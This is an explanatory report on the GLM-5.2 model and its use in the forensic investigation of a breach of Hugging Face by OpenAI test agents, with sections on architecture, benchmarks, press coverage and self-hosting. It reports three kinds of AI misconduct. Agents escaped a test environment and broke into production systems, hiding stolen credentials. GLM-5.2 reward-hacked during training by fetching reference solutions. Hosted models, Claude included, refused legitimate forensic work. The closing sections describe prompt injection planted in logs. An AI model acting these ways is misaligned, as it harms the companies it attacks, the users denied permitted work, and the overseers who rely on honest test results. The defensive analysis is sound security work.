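The saving is also smaller for shorter texts. By the same count, the total falls by a factor of only about 1.4 at 100,000 tokens, because the indexers have much less to go through, and for a short question IndexShare saves almost nothing.

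Even at full length, cutting multiplications does not reduce the time proportionally. To write each token, the chips must fetch the parameters and the stored records of earlier tokens from memory, and they often spend longer waiting for this data than calculating. Raschka points out that IndexShare does not shrink those records as much as it cuts multiplications, and that scheduling and data transfers also take time. Indexers also use low-precision arithmetic, which chips do quickly, so removing an indexer saves less time than the number of multiplications suggests.

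Bai and colleagues kept a quarter of the indexers in their 30-billion-parameter model and tested it on texts of different lengths. With 200,000 tokens, the time to read the text fell from 19.5 seconds to 10.7, making reading 1.82 times as fast. Writing sped up from 58 tokens per second to 86, or 1.48 times as fast. With 10,000 tokens, reading and writing were each about 1.25 times as fast.

Removing half the indexers from GLM-5, which has almost the same design as GLM-5.2, also reportedly made it about 1.2 times as fast. None of these tests used GLM-5.2 at a million tokens, where the gain should be larger, but they give no reason to expect a 2.9-fold speed-up.

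### How Z.ai trained it

GLM-5.2 builds on GLM-5.1, which builds on GLM-5. Z.ai trained GLM-5 to predict text on 28.5 trillion tokens, up from 23 trillion for the much smaller GLM-4.5. Z.ai extended the context window for GLM-5.2 and focused on long agent tasks, such as large programming projects, automated research and complex debugging.

Much of this later training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a high score. Z.ai had to change its method because the tasks had become so long. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that earlier GLM models learned through Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose a model tries a task eight times, scoring 1 for each of two successes and 0 for each of six failures. The average score is 0.25.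 Training encourages the two successes, which are 0.75 above the average, and discourages the six failures, which are 0.25 below it.

For GLM-5.2, the attempts ran so long that Z.ai divided them into pieces and could no longer average them easily. It switched to Proximal Policy Optimization, which evaluates each attempt separately, using a second model called the critic to predict from any point how well the attempt will turn out. If the critic predicts a score of 0.6 after two hours of work and the attempt then succeeds, the later steps get credit for the remaining 0.4. The model can therefore learn from one long attempt without seven others for comparison, but this depends on the critic's predictions being reasonably good.

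Z.ai also merged more than ten expert models into GLM-5.2. These were whole models, unlike the small experts inside each layer.

Reinforcement learning had a side effect that was also seen in the breach. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 tried to game its training tests more often than GLM-5.1 had. The grader for a coding task usually checks only whether the finished program passes a set of tests, so an agent with tools can pass by finding someone else's answer, for instance by downloading the reference solution from the code-sharing site GitHub.

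This is reward hacking, as was the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, though downloading a public file is far less serious than breaking into a company. The increase may partly reflect better skills, since a more capable agent finds more shortcuts. A model rewarded for this learns to look for answers instead of learning to program.

Z.ai responded with a two-stage filter that checks for cheating, as The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reported. Such a filter can keep a model from benefiting from known tricks, but it can't do much about tricks nobody has noticed.

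### How good was it at launch?

The scores below are from June 2026 and come from *GLM-5.2-FP8*. All four tests measure software engineering. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has tasks on a computer's command line, and SWE-bench Pro tests whether a model can fix reported problems in real programs. FrontierSWE has very difficult tasks, and SWE-Marathon has very long ones. Z.ai compared its model with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, among others.

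| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Conditions for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.0 | 63.5 | 85 | 84 | Terminus-2 software, 256,000-token context, four-hour limit |
| SWE-bench Pro | 62.1 | 58.4 | 69.2 | 58.6 | OpenHands software with a tailored prompt, 400,000-token context |
| FrontierSWE | 74.4 | 30.5 | 75.1 | 72.6 | Run by the company Proximal, one-million-token context, maximum effort |
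| SWE-Marathon | 13.0 | 1.0 | 26.0 | 12.0 | Run by the company Abundant AI, one-million-token context, maximum effort |

GLM-5.2 was a clear improvement on GLM-5.1, especially on the longest tasks. Its gap with the American models varied by test. On FrontierSWE, it trailed Anthropic's Opus models by just a few percentage points, which The Decoder reported as the gap on hours-long coding tasks. But Opus 4.8 scored twice as high as GLM-5.2 on SWE-Marathon, and led it by 21 points on NL2Repo, in which a model writes a whole program from a description. GLM-5.2 was closer to GPT-5.5 and beat it on three of the four tests in the table.

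A model's ranking can depend on its harness, the program that lets it run commands and shows it the results. Terminus-2 and OpenHands are both harnesses. Z.ai also published the best Terminal-Bench result it knew of for each model in any harness. In that comparison, GLM-5.2 scored 82.7 and Opus 4.8 scored 78.9, but Z.ai had removed the time limit for its GLM-5.2 run.

Raschka reproduces a chart from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that gave GLM-5.2 a coding score of 68.8 at launch, against 56.7 for Opus 4.8. This is hard to reconcile with Z.ai's own table, where Opus leads on eight of the nine coding results. Raschka advises treating all these numbers as dated snapshots because the harnesses, prompts and context limits vary so much.

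The test-gaming that Z.ai found in training is another reason to be cautious about these results. Z.ai cut off internet access for two of its other coding tests and used rules and a language model to catch cheating on NL2Repo. It describes no such precautions for SWE-bench Pro or Terminal-Bench. Two of the four results in the table came from outside companies, which makes them somewhat more convincing.

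The comparison also left out Anthropic's stronger model, Claude Fable 5, which was suspended under the export controls at the time. So even in June, nearly matching Opus 4.8 on some tests did not mean that GLM-5.2 matched the best American model.

By December 2026, GLM-5.2 was no longer Z.ai's best model. In August, the company had announced GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model with further training, and published new scores for GLM-5.2 with it. SemiAnalysis lists GLM-5.2 at 67.5 on FrontierSWE, down from 74.4, and at 19.4 on a revised version of SWE-Marathon, up from 13.0. GLM-5.2 scored 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, the harder successor to the test on which it had scored 81.0 in June.

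Anthropic and OpenAI have also replaced the models in Z.ai's table with newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 series, so the narrow gaps of June no longer show where GLM-5.2 stands. Its design has held up better. Raschka lists Hy4, from the Chinese company Tencent, among the models that also use IndexShare.

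## What did GLM-5.2 do in the investigation, and did it stop the attack?

GLM-5.2 did not stop the attack. Hugging Face's security team cut off the agents' access on 13 July. GLM-5.2 helped decode the agents' disguised payloads, work out the order of events and identify the credentials the agents had taken. The company credits the model by name only with this forensic analysis, but several news outlets reported that it had detected or contained the attack.

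### Detection

A language model helped detect the intrusion, but Hugging Face has not said which one. The company uses a language model to triage its security alerts, separating real threats from the daily noise. Hugging Face wrote in its 16 July disclosure that linking several of these signals had exposed the compromise.

The warning reached staff later than it should have. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's July timeline, reports that an AI security agent combined signals from several layers of security software into a coherent picture of an attack. But the system misjudged how serious the attack was and did not alert the person on call, so the team lost time. noze, summarising the same timeline, writes that the signals were never combined while the attack was running. ZenML's version fits the disclosure better,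 because according to the disclosure, linking the signals exposed the attack.

Part of the difficulty was that the early probes looked minor. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, explains on the SANS page that each one fell below the threshold for escalation. If a system calls a person only for alerts that score at least 7 out of 10, for example, fifty alerts that score 2 would not trigger a call, even if the same intruder caused all of them.

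The weekend probably also contributed to the delay. The agents entered the production systems on a Saturday, and Hugging Face cut them off on the Monday. The company's list of repairs includes alerting that reaches a responder "in minutes, any day of the week".

### Containment

Once involved, the security team found that the agents were getting in through the software that reads dataset configuration files. According to ZenML, the team shut that software down and cut the agents' access to the internal network. The provider of the agents' outside base helped shut the base down.

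AI tools may also have helped contain the attack. Yang (2026), in *GPT内测失控，入侵Hugging Face！GLM-5.2追查万条记录救场*, a report for a Chinese technology outlet, wrote that the security team "and agents" blocked the activity after the detection system found it. Yang did not say which model the agents used and mentioned GLM-5.2 only in connection with the forensic work.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee co-wrote, lists three measures that worked. Hugging Face replaced credentials on a large scale, rebuilt servers from clean copies instead of repairing them, and used AI to reconstruct the timeline. GLM-5.2's known contribution was to the timeline reconstruction.

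### How the forensic analysis worked

The disclosure and the July timeline divide the credit for the forensic work roughly as follows:

| Step | Result | Credited to |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the logs | Records from the agents' outside base and from Hugging Face's own systems | The security team |
| Grouping the actions | 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters | No particular tool |
| Decoding payloads | Most payloads readable | Open-weight models, "in particular" GLM-5.2 |
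| Rebuilding the timeline | Five days of activity in nine phases | Analysis agents using GLM-5.2 |
| Listing exposed credentials | About four times as many as a simple search had found | Analysis agents using GLM-5.2 |
| Separating real damage from decoys | No figures published | Analysis agents using GLM-5.2 |
| Building a viewer for the records | A tool for browsing actions and payloads | GLM-5.2, as a helper |

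Hugging Face ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The words "in particular" suggest that other open-weight models were also involved, but Hugging Face named no others in the summary of its timeline, which Schneier on Security quotes.

Investigators matched log entries from the agents' outside base to commands and to answers the agents had submitted to the test. They then compared these entries with Hugging Face's records from its API and its dataset-processing servers, which gave them two records of many events. If the outside log recorded a command being sent and a Hugging Face server recorded it arriving a moment later, they could be fairly sure that it had run.

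Grouping related actions still left more than 6,000 clusters to examine, with fewer than three actions in each on average. Hugging Face used analysis agents to go through the entire log. The log was probably too long for GLM-5.2 to read at once, so the agents presumably worked on it in parts.

**Decoding the payloads.** The agents had disguised much of the data they sent and stole. They cut it into pieces, compressed it and scrambled it with a key, using an operation called XOR. XOR compares two strings of bits and writes 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. For example, computers store the letter K as 01001011. With the key 01100110, XOR turns it into 00101101, the code for a hyphen. Applying the same key again turns the hyphen back into K.

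Someone searching the logs for a password would therefore miss it. Investigators first had to recognise the scheme, find the key and put the pieces back in order. The agents had numbered the pieces of longer messages, which made them easier to reorder. They had also leaked the key, and ZenML says parts of it were scattered across the logs. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to recover both the scheme and the key.

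According to noze, a simple search of the logs had found only 25% of the secrets (passwords, keys and similar credentials), so decoding the payloads roughly quadrupled the number found. The 25% is a share of the secrets Hugging Face eventually found, and the agents may have taken more. The company says it deciphered "most" of the payloads, so the rest may contain uncounted secrets.

It is harder to say how impressive this was as code-breaking. XOR with a leaked key is weak protection, and an experienced analyst could have broken it. Once the scheme and key are known, a program can decode the remaining files without a language model. GLM-5.2's contribution was probably spotting the pattern quickly in a very large, messy log.

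**Rebuilding the timeline.** The decoded actions show that the attack was uneven. noze gives these daily totals:

| Day | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Setting up the outside base and a way to send commands |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering production and spreading between machines |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
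| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

About 44% of the actions took place on 11 July. The early signs were easy to miss partly because there were few actions the day before.

GLM-5.2 listed credentials the agents had seen. Investigators need such a list because an intruder can use any credential that stays valid to get back in, and Hugging Face also needed it to work out what the agents could have reached. But Hugging Face replaced tokens and keys even for clusters the agents had not directly accessed, which protected it against any credentials the analysis had missed. It would therefore have replaced many of the same credentials without GLM-5.2.

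**Separating real damage from decoys.** Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure that the analysis had separated "genuine impact from decoy activity". But Lee describes logs full of the agents' written reasoning and benchmark code that looked like rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). Lee writes that the team could not tell this code from real rootkits, so it rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure.

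These accounts can both be true. The team may have decided to rebuild before the analysis was finished, or it may have preferred not to risk the company's systems on a model's judgement that a suspicious file was harmless. Either way, Hugging Face did not treat the sorting of decoys as reliable enough to make rebuilding unnecessary.

### Did it replace days of work with hours?

Hugging Face estimated that its analysis agents did "in hours what would usually take days", but it has not published a timed comparison.

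The estimate is believable for work done by hand. If an investigator spent just one minute on each cluster, 6,280 clusters would take about 105 hours, or 13 eight-hour days. A team of five would need between two and three days. But investigators normally use scripts and search tools on a log of this size, so the fair comparison would be with a skilled team using those.

The claim of hours also can't describe the whole investigation, because on 16 July, three days after the attack ended, Hugging Face was still assessing whether the agents had reached customer data. On 27 July it published its list of what they had accessed. The claim probably refers to the first pass through the log.

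The claim is also about the method, of which GLM-5.2 was only one part. Hugging Face did not publish a test of another model on the same logs. Claude had refused a large part of the work, so the company never learned how well it would have done the rest. Hugging Face could have compared GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's models after OpenAI admitted the company to its trusted access programme on 21 July. That would have shown whether GLM-5.2 was especially good at the work or simply did not refuse it.

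### How accurate was the analysis?

Hugging Face published no error rate. This is not a serious problem for some of the steps, because their results are easy to check. A key is right if it turns the payload into readable text, a password can be tested by trying it, and a claim that the agents ran a command on a server can be compared with the server's own records.

Judgements are harder to check. If a model labels a damaging action as a decoy, the output won't show the mistake, and a team working quickly through thousands of clusters might never recheck that one. Auditing a few hundred randomly chosen clusters would have given some idea of how often the model made this kind of mistake.

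OpenAI's later account allows a partial check because OpenAI had the agents' transcripts. It broadly agrees with Hugging Face's account of when and how the agents got in, but differs in two ways.

First, Hugging Face's timeline described one attacking agent, although about 700 took part. The error isn't the model's fault if the logs it received did not distinguish between the agents, but it shows that a fluent reconstruction can get a basic fact wrong.

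The other difference concerns Hugging Face's code. noze reports that the July review found no unauthorised changes to the company's repositories. OpenAI says agents modified a private repository on 13 July, so the review appears to have missed that change. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has said whether the logs were incomplete or whether GLM-5.2 or the staff overlooked it.

breached.company (2026), a security news site, counts four independent accounts of the breach and writes that they corroborate each other on the forensics. That is too generous. Two of the four come from OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research did not check the extent of the intrusion, and the fourth, from the software company JFrog, concerns a flaw in its own product that the agents used to get out of OpenAI's test environment.

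### Was GLM-5.2 "a key part of our defense"?

Hugging Face has called GLM-5.2 "a key part of our defense", which is a reasonable description of forensic analysis, although it seems to support a larger role. After security teams cut off an intruder, they still have to find out which credentials are exposed, which machines they can trust and whether the intruder has left a way back in before they consider the incident over. Most people would call this work defence, and a model that finds three quarters of the stolen secrets contributes to all of it.

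Containment and analysis may also have overlapped. The security team retrieved the outside logs while trying to stop the intrusion, and Lee writes that the responders switched to GLM-5.2 "mid-incident". The model may have decoded some payloads while the team was still closing off access, and the team may have used the results to decide where to look.

However, neither the disclosure nor the summary of the timeline describes any such help. The size of the log also suggests that the main analysis came late. Hugging Face later recovered 16,483 actions that the agents had taken by the end of 12 July. The analysis described in the disclosure covered a full log of more than 17,000 events, so the log must have run well into 13 July, the day the team cut access, and the analysis can't have been finished before then.

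GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face defend itself, if defense includes recovery. However, Hugging Face has not said that the model contained the attack.

### How the press described it

Some early coverage correctly distinguished GLM-5.2's role from the detection of the intrusion. On 20 July, Axios reported that AI had helped detect the intrusion and separately described GLM-5.2 as the model Hugging Face used for analysis. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* made the same distinction the next day.

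Other outlets credited GLM-5.2 with both detecting and analysing the attack. In Fortune on 20 July, Forlini wrote that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model "to detect the attack and understand its scope". Hugging Face did use GLM-5.2 to understand the scope, but the claim about detection probably comes from the opening of the disclosure, where the company wrote that it had "detected and dissected" the attack largely with its own AI. A reader who knows the name of only one model could easily assume that it did both. The triage system could in principle have used GLM-5.2, which had been out for almost a month, but the disclosure introduced the model as a replacement for the hosted models that had refused to analyse the logs.

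Sherman (2026) makes the same mistake in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, an analysis for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Sherman wrote that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to "detect and respond to the breach", and argued that a ban on Chinese models would have kept an American company from defending its networks. On the evidence, the team could still have shut the agents out under a ban, but the investigation would have been slower or Hugging Face would have had to find another open-weight model.

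The claim about containment came two days after Fortune's article, in the South China Morning Post's *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026). According to that title, the model contained the attack by itself. Shen wrote only that it "has helped contain" the attack, and according to the article's other headline, Hugging Face deployed the model "to contain" the attack, which gives the purpose but not the result. Hugging Face's account supports none of these three claims.

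The Reuters story that AsiaOne published on 23 July opened with the use of a Chinese model "to rein in a rogue agent", and its headline referred to the model's role in "stopping" the agent. Both wrongly suggested that the model had stopped the agent, but the next paragraph correctly reported that Hugging Face had used the model to analyse data from the hack.

TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI* followed on 3 August and credited Reuters. The article reports only that engineers used the model to examine information from the incident, which does not support its headline's claim that GLM-5.2 had "contained 'rogue' OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol". Hugging Face's detailed timeline had been public for a week by then.

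The TechRadar article has other problems. Its headline names only GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for roughly 5% of the agents' activity. It claims that GLM-5.2 succeeded where American models "failed woefully", although those models had refused requests rather than tried and failed. It says OpenAI "later revealed" its trusted access programme, which Axios had described in April.

Chinese coverage varied just as much. Hua (2026), in *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？*, wrote on 20 July that GLM-5.2 had finally helped Hugging Face complete its defence, though the article described the detection system and the log analysis separately. The Securities Times' headline of 23 July, *Hugging Face遭遇AI智能体网络安全事件 智谱GLM-5.2接手“查案”*, was more exact, describing GLM-5.2 as taking over "investigating the case". On the same day, the state news agency Xinhua presented the model as helping to resolve the crisis.

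The clearest correction came on 22 October, when EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) compared Xinhua's description with Hugging Face's timeline. It pointed out that the timeline places GLM-5.2's role in the investigation after the security team had contained the intrusion.

### Did the breach make GLM-5.2 popular?

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 on 25 June, two weeks before the attack, as the latest Chinese model to capture Silicon Valley's attention. Axios reported that it cost roughly half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

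Hugging Face had helped promote GLM-5.2 before the breach. Machine Heart's *Hugging Face Funds 6‑Hour Free Compute for GLM‑5.2* reported in June that Hugging Face was paying for up to six hours of free use worldwide, the first time it had done this for a Chinese open-weight model. Hugging Face's staff therefore already knew the model, which may be why they chose it when Claude refused.

The figures most often cited for the model's success cover a longer period than the aftermath of the breach. Reuters reported on 23 July that GLM-5.2 had rapidly climbed the usage charts on OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many models. Reuters gave no ranking and measured the climb from the model's launch in June. OpenRouter counts only requests that pass through it, so its charts would not include a company that followed Hugging Face's example and ran the model on its own machines.

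Z.ai's shares rose nearly nine-fold between their Hong Kong debut in January and the Reuters story, but only about a week of that period came after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Particle's *Zhipu Releases Open-Source GLM-5* reported an earlier jump of about 30% after the company launched GLM-5, two versions before GLM-5.2. Z.ai also raised about $4 billion in a share sale in July, but this may have come before the disclosure, since Reuters dated it only to "earlier this month".

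Measuring the effect of the breach would require the share price and the number of requests just before 16 July and again some days later. The comparison would still be difficult because Moonshot, another Chinese company, released its open-weight model Kimi K3 in the same week as the disclosure, which drew attention to Chinese AI companies in general. OpenAI's admission on 21 July also brought a second round of coverage, so any response by investors or developers would have been spread over several days.

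Reuters nevertheless described the fallout as "another boost" for Chinese open-weight models. That is a plausible reading of the publicity. Hugging Face, which many AI developers use every day, published a guide on 20 July, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), urging security teams to prepare a model on their own machines. The evidence does not show how many teams did so, or how many chose GLM-5.2.

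Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. It trained the model specifically to find software vulnerabilities and at first gave access only to selected security partners, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August. A company attacked that week could still have downloaded GLM-5.2 without asking anyone, but would have needed Z.ai's approval to use GLM-5.3.

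## What does it take to run GLM-5.2 on one's own machines?

Running GLM-5.2 at a useful speed takes a server with several data-centre chips, usually eight, even after heavy compression. The download is free, but all 753 billion parameters have to fit in memory.

### How much memory do the parameters need?

The memory needed in gigabytes is the number of parameters in billions times the bits per parameter, divided by eight because a byte has eight bits. Z.ai's original files use 16 bits per parameter, so they need 753.3 × 16 / 8 = 1,507 GB.

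A typical AI server has eight chips. It has 640 GB of memory with 80 GB chips, such as NVIDIA's H100, and 1,128 GB with NVIDIA's 141 GB H200.

| Bits per parameter | Memory for parameters | Eight 80 GB chips (640 GB) | Eight 141 GB chips (1,128 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,507 GB | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| 8 | 753 GB | Does not fit | Fits, with 375 GB left |
| 4.5 | 424 GB | Fits, with 216 GB left | Fits, with 704 GB left |

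At 16 bits per parameter, the model would need at least two of the larger servers working together. Most organisations would therefore use a quantised version, which stores the parameters with fewer bits each.

### How quantisation works, and what it loses

The 4.5 in the table comes from NVFP4, a format NVIDIA designed for its newer chips. According to eigen-ai-labs' *GLM-5.2-NVFP4*, the format stores each parameter as a 4-bit value and adds one 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 parameters, for an average of 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits per parameter.

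A 4-bit value in this format can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. Suppose the largest parameter in a group of 16 is 0.12. A scaling factor of 0.02 makes the largest value, 6, stand for 0.12. Another parameter in the group, 0.052, is 2.6 times the scaling factor, so it rounds to 3 and becomes 0.06. A third, 0.011, rounds to 0.5 and becomes 0.01.

Rounding makes almost every parameter slightly wrong, but many of the errors cancel out because the model adds up thousands of products at a time. The worst case is a group with one unusually large parameter, because the group then needs a large scaling factor, which can round the other parameters to zero. Keeping groups small limits how many parameters this affects.

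NVIDIA (2026) measured the effect on GLM-5.2 by comparing its 4-bit version with Z.ai's 8-bit one:

| Test | What it measures | 8-bit | 4-bit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 89.52 | 89.39 | −0.13 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 49.85 | 49.04 | −0.81 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 74.95 | 75.81 | +0.86 |
| AA-LCR | Finding information in long texts | 69.38 | 70.13 | +0.75 |
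| τ²-Bench Telecom | Using tools in customer service | 97.90 | 98.25 | +0.35 |

The 4-bit version did better on three of the five tests. Rounding is unlikely to improve a model, so most of these differences are probably noise, and any real loss on these tests is small. But NVIDIA did not include the 16-bit original, so the comparison leaves out any loss from rounding 16 bits to 8. None of the tests involves security work. Decoding a payload can depend on copying a long key exactly, so a small loss of precision might matter more there than in a science quiz.

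### Why files in the same format have different sizes

NVIDIA lists a 4-bit GLM-5.2 in its software catalogue at 432.95 GB. Two versions by other developers are about 410 GB (*GLM 5.2 NVFP4*) and about 459 GB (Lorbus, *GLM-5.2-NVFP4*). The simple calculation gave 424 GB.

One reason is that developers leave different parts of the model uncompressed. NVIDIA quantises only the experts that the routers choose between. The experts in the main layers hold about 725 billion parameters, which take 408 GB at 4.5 bits each. The remaining 28.6 billion parameters take another 57 GB if they stay at 16 bits, bringing the total to 465 GB.

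That looks too large for a file of 432.95 GB, but the two figures agree almost exactly if the catalogue counts a gigabyte as 1,073,741,824 bytes, as a lot of software does, instead of one billion. Lorbus seems to count the same way, since it lists the 16-bit original at 1.37 TB rather than 1.507 TB. Its own file would then be about 493 GB, counting a gigabyte as one billion bytes. Anyone planning a server from these listings could underestimate the file sizes by 7%.

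### The version Hugging Face ran

noze reports that Hugging Face used nvidia/GLM-5.2-NVFP4, which is the version in NVIDIA's comparison. NVIDIA released it on 25 June, nine days after the original and two weeks before the attack, under the same MIT licence.

NVIDIA supports this version only on Blackwell, its newer generation of chips. It tested the model on B200 and B300 chips, and its example command splits the model across eight of them. Hugging Face presumably had similar hardware. *GLM 5.2 NVFP4* lists older chips as suitable for its file, including a set of eight H100s. These older chips have no built-in 4-bit arithmetic, so the software has to convert the values as it runs, which keeps the memory savings but loses some of the speed.

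### Long logs need more memory

The model also has to store data about every token it has read, which its attention uses when processing later tokens. GLM-5.2 keeps this data small. Going by the configuration figures SemiAnalysis lists, each of the 78 layers stores 576 numbers per token, and each of the 21 indexers stores another 128. At 16 bits per number, this is about 95 kilobytes per token, or 100 GB for a full context of one million tokens.

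It would seem that 100 GB fits easily into the 216 GB left over on the smaller server. The trouble is that in the simplest way of splitting this kind of model, every chip keeps its own full copy of the stored data. The software also needs working space. NVIDIA's example command gives 80% of each chip's memory to the parameters and the stored data together. With the roughly 440 GB that *GLM 5.2 NVFP4* takes up once loaded, the same setting would leave room for the following:

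| Chips | Usable memory per chip | Parameters per chip | Left for stored data | Tokens that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of 141 GB | 113 GB | 110 GB | 3 GB | About 30,000 |
| Eight of 80 GB | 64 GB | 55 GB | 9 GB | About 95,000 |
| Eight of 141 GB | 113 GB | 55 GB | 58 GB | About 600,000 |

These figures are rough, and an experienced engineer can improve on them, for instance by storing the data at 8 bits or dividing it between the chips. Agents working at the same time share the space, so ten agents on the eight 80 GB chips would have fewer than 10,000 tokens each. A team that wants to analyse a large log quickly should therefore plan for much more memory than the parameters take up.

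### What does it cost to rent?

In late 2025, specialised cloud companies charged very roughly $5 an hour to rent one B200 AI chip, and the biggest general cloud companies charged up to about three times as much. At those prices, renting eight chips for five days, about as long as the attack on Hugging Face lasted, would cost roughly $4,800 to $14,400. Prices change from month to month, and demand for chips has grown a great deal since then, so a team would need a current quote to set its budget.

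Either figure is small next to the cost of a serious breach, but keeping the server running all year in case of an attack would cost about $350,000 even at the lower price. It is cheaper to store the files and rent the chips only when an attack happens. Chips may not be available that day, but a team can reduce that risk by reserving some or opening accounts with two providers.

An organization should download the files before it needs them. Downloading 465 GB takes about an hour on a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and the site that hosts the files may be under attack, as Hugging Face was in July.

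### Preparing before an attack

In its disclosure, Hugging Face advised having a model ready before an attack. The company's guide of 20 July, which Boudier wrote with Enrique Hernández Calabrés for security teams in large companies, builds on that advice.

Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this advice, since it makes money partly by hosting open-weight models for companies. But some security specialists who do not sell model hosting agree. SANS reports similar advice from Rob T. Lee and recommends treating hosted AI as a dependency that can fail at the worst moment. noze adds that a company's incident plan should name the model to use when the usual one refuses.

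Aleinikov (2026), in *Local LLMs for Cybersecurity*, recommends choosing a model by the task and the available memory. A team that mainly sorts alerts can use a smaller model than one that has to decode payloads. A team choosing in December 2026 would also consider GLM-5.3, whose parameters Z.ai released on 28 August. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, points out that its licence is not the MIT licence, which makes the legal position more complicated. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so it needs about the same hardware.

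**Deploying.** The team should start the model on the hardware it would use in an emergency and write down the exact versions of everything. NVIDIA's instructions use the latest release of SGLang, the program that runs the model, so following them in December could install a different version than in July, and that version might not work.

Aleinikov advises testing the quality of the evidence a model produces. One way is to hide 20 passwords, some of them disguised, in the log of an old or simulated incident. If the model reports 18 passwords and 15 are real, it has missed five and invented three. Invented passwords waste time, but missed ones are worse because each could let an intruder back in. The team should test the quantised version, because that is the one it will use.

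A team can rehearse switching to a model it runs itself with an exercise that starts when the hosted model refuses to help. The team then learns how long it takes to get its own model running, who has the authority to rent the chips, and whether anyone on duty on a Saturday night knows how to make the switch. As far as is known, Hugging Face had not rehearsed its switch to GLM-5.2.

Hugging Face's offer of six hours of free computing for GLM-5.2 was a June promotion for a new model. It was not meant for victims of attacks, though Hua's mention of it at the end of a description of the breach could suggest otherwise. Six hours would be far too short for an investigation that lasts days.

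### What stays private

Analyzing an attack log with a hosted model means sending the log to another company. This is dangerous because the log contains passwords, and in a large breach nobody knows at first which of them still work.

Hugging Face called privacy the "second benefit" of running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and wrote that no attacker data and none of the credentials left its environment. That can be strictly true only of its work with GLM-5.2, because Hugging Face had first tried hosted models, and a provider has to receive a request before it can block it. If those requests included raw parts of the log, some attacker data had already left. Hugging Face has not said whether it removed the credentials from the requests before sending them.

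Removing them is harder than it sounds. A script can replace each password with a label such as "secret 17" and store the list of labels and passwords locally. But a simple search found only a quarter of the secrets in Hugging Face's log. A script that relied on such a search would have sent the other three quarters to the provider, disguised in a way that was easy to undo.

Renting chips is a middle option. The cloud company owns the machines, but it does not normally read what its customers run on them, and no AI provider keeps a record of the requests. If the intruder has stolen cloud credentials, as OpenAI's agents did, the team should rent from a separate account that those credentials cannot open.

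### Security duties that pass to the operator

The provider of a hosted model secures the servers and watches for abuse. An organisation that runs its own model has to do both itself, at a time when it may not fully trust its own network.

Running GLM-5.2 safely includes checking the downloaded files, because anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face and some uploads are malicious. Hive Security describes a fake OpenAI repository containing a program that stole information from Windows computers. The repository reached the top of the site's trending list and recorded 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. GLM-5.2 has many unofficial versions, and even legitimate ones may be unfinished. For example, eigen-ai-labs published its version with a note that quality checks were still in progress.

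Hive Security recommends pinning the files to a specific hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte. A matching hash shows that the files are the ones the team tested, but not that they are safe, so the team also needs to check who published them.

It should also check for code that comes with the model. NVIDIA's example command turns on an option that lets SGLang run Python code from the model's repository. Although convenient with NVIDIA's own release, this option is dangerous if the model comes from a stranger's copy of NVIDIA's page. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face partly through a similar feature for datasets.

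**Isolating the model.** The server should have no route to the internet and no access to live systems. Example commands for starting the server are often too open. The one for *GLM 5.2 NVFP4* makes the server accept requests from any machine that can reach it. That is fine on a closed test network, but on a company's network it would let an intruder use the model.

Investigators need a record of what each analysis agent read, which commands it ran and what it concluded, so they can trace mistakes later. This record will contain the same passwords as the evidence, so it needs the same protection.

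Anyone using GLM-5.2 to read attack logs needs to guard against instructions planted in them. A language model reads instructions and evidence as one stream of text, so it can mistake one for the other. An attacker who expects an AI to read the logs could leave a line saying that the security team has approved everything from a certain address. If the model treats that line as true, it will classify evidence of real damage as harmless.

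This could happen without the attacker intending it. OpenAI's agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files, many with instructions for other agents. An analysis agent that reads these instructions might think they are meant for it.

The US standards agency NIST tested how well GLM-5.2 resists hijacking, in which outside text takes over an agent. It found that the model may be more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. This is only mildly reassuring, because no current language model resists such attacks reliably.

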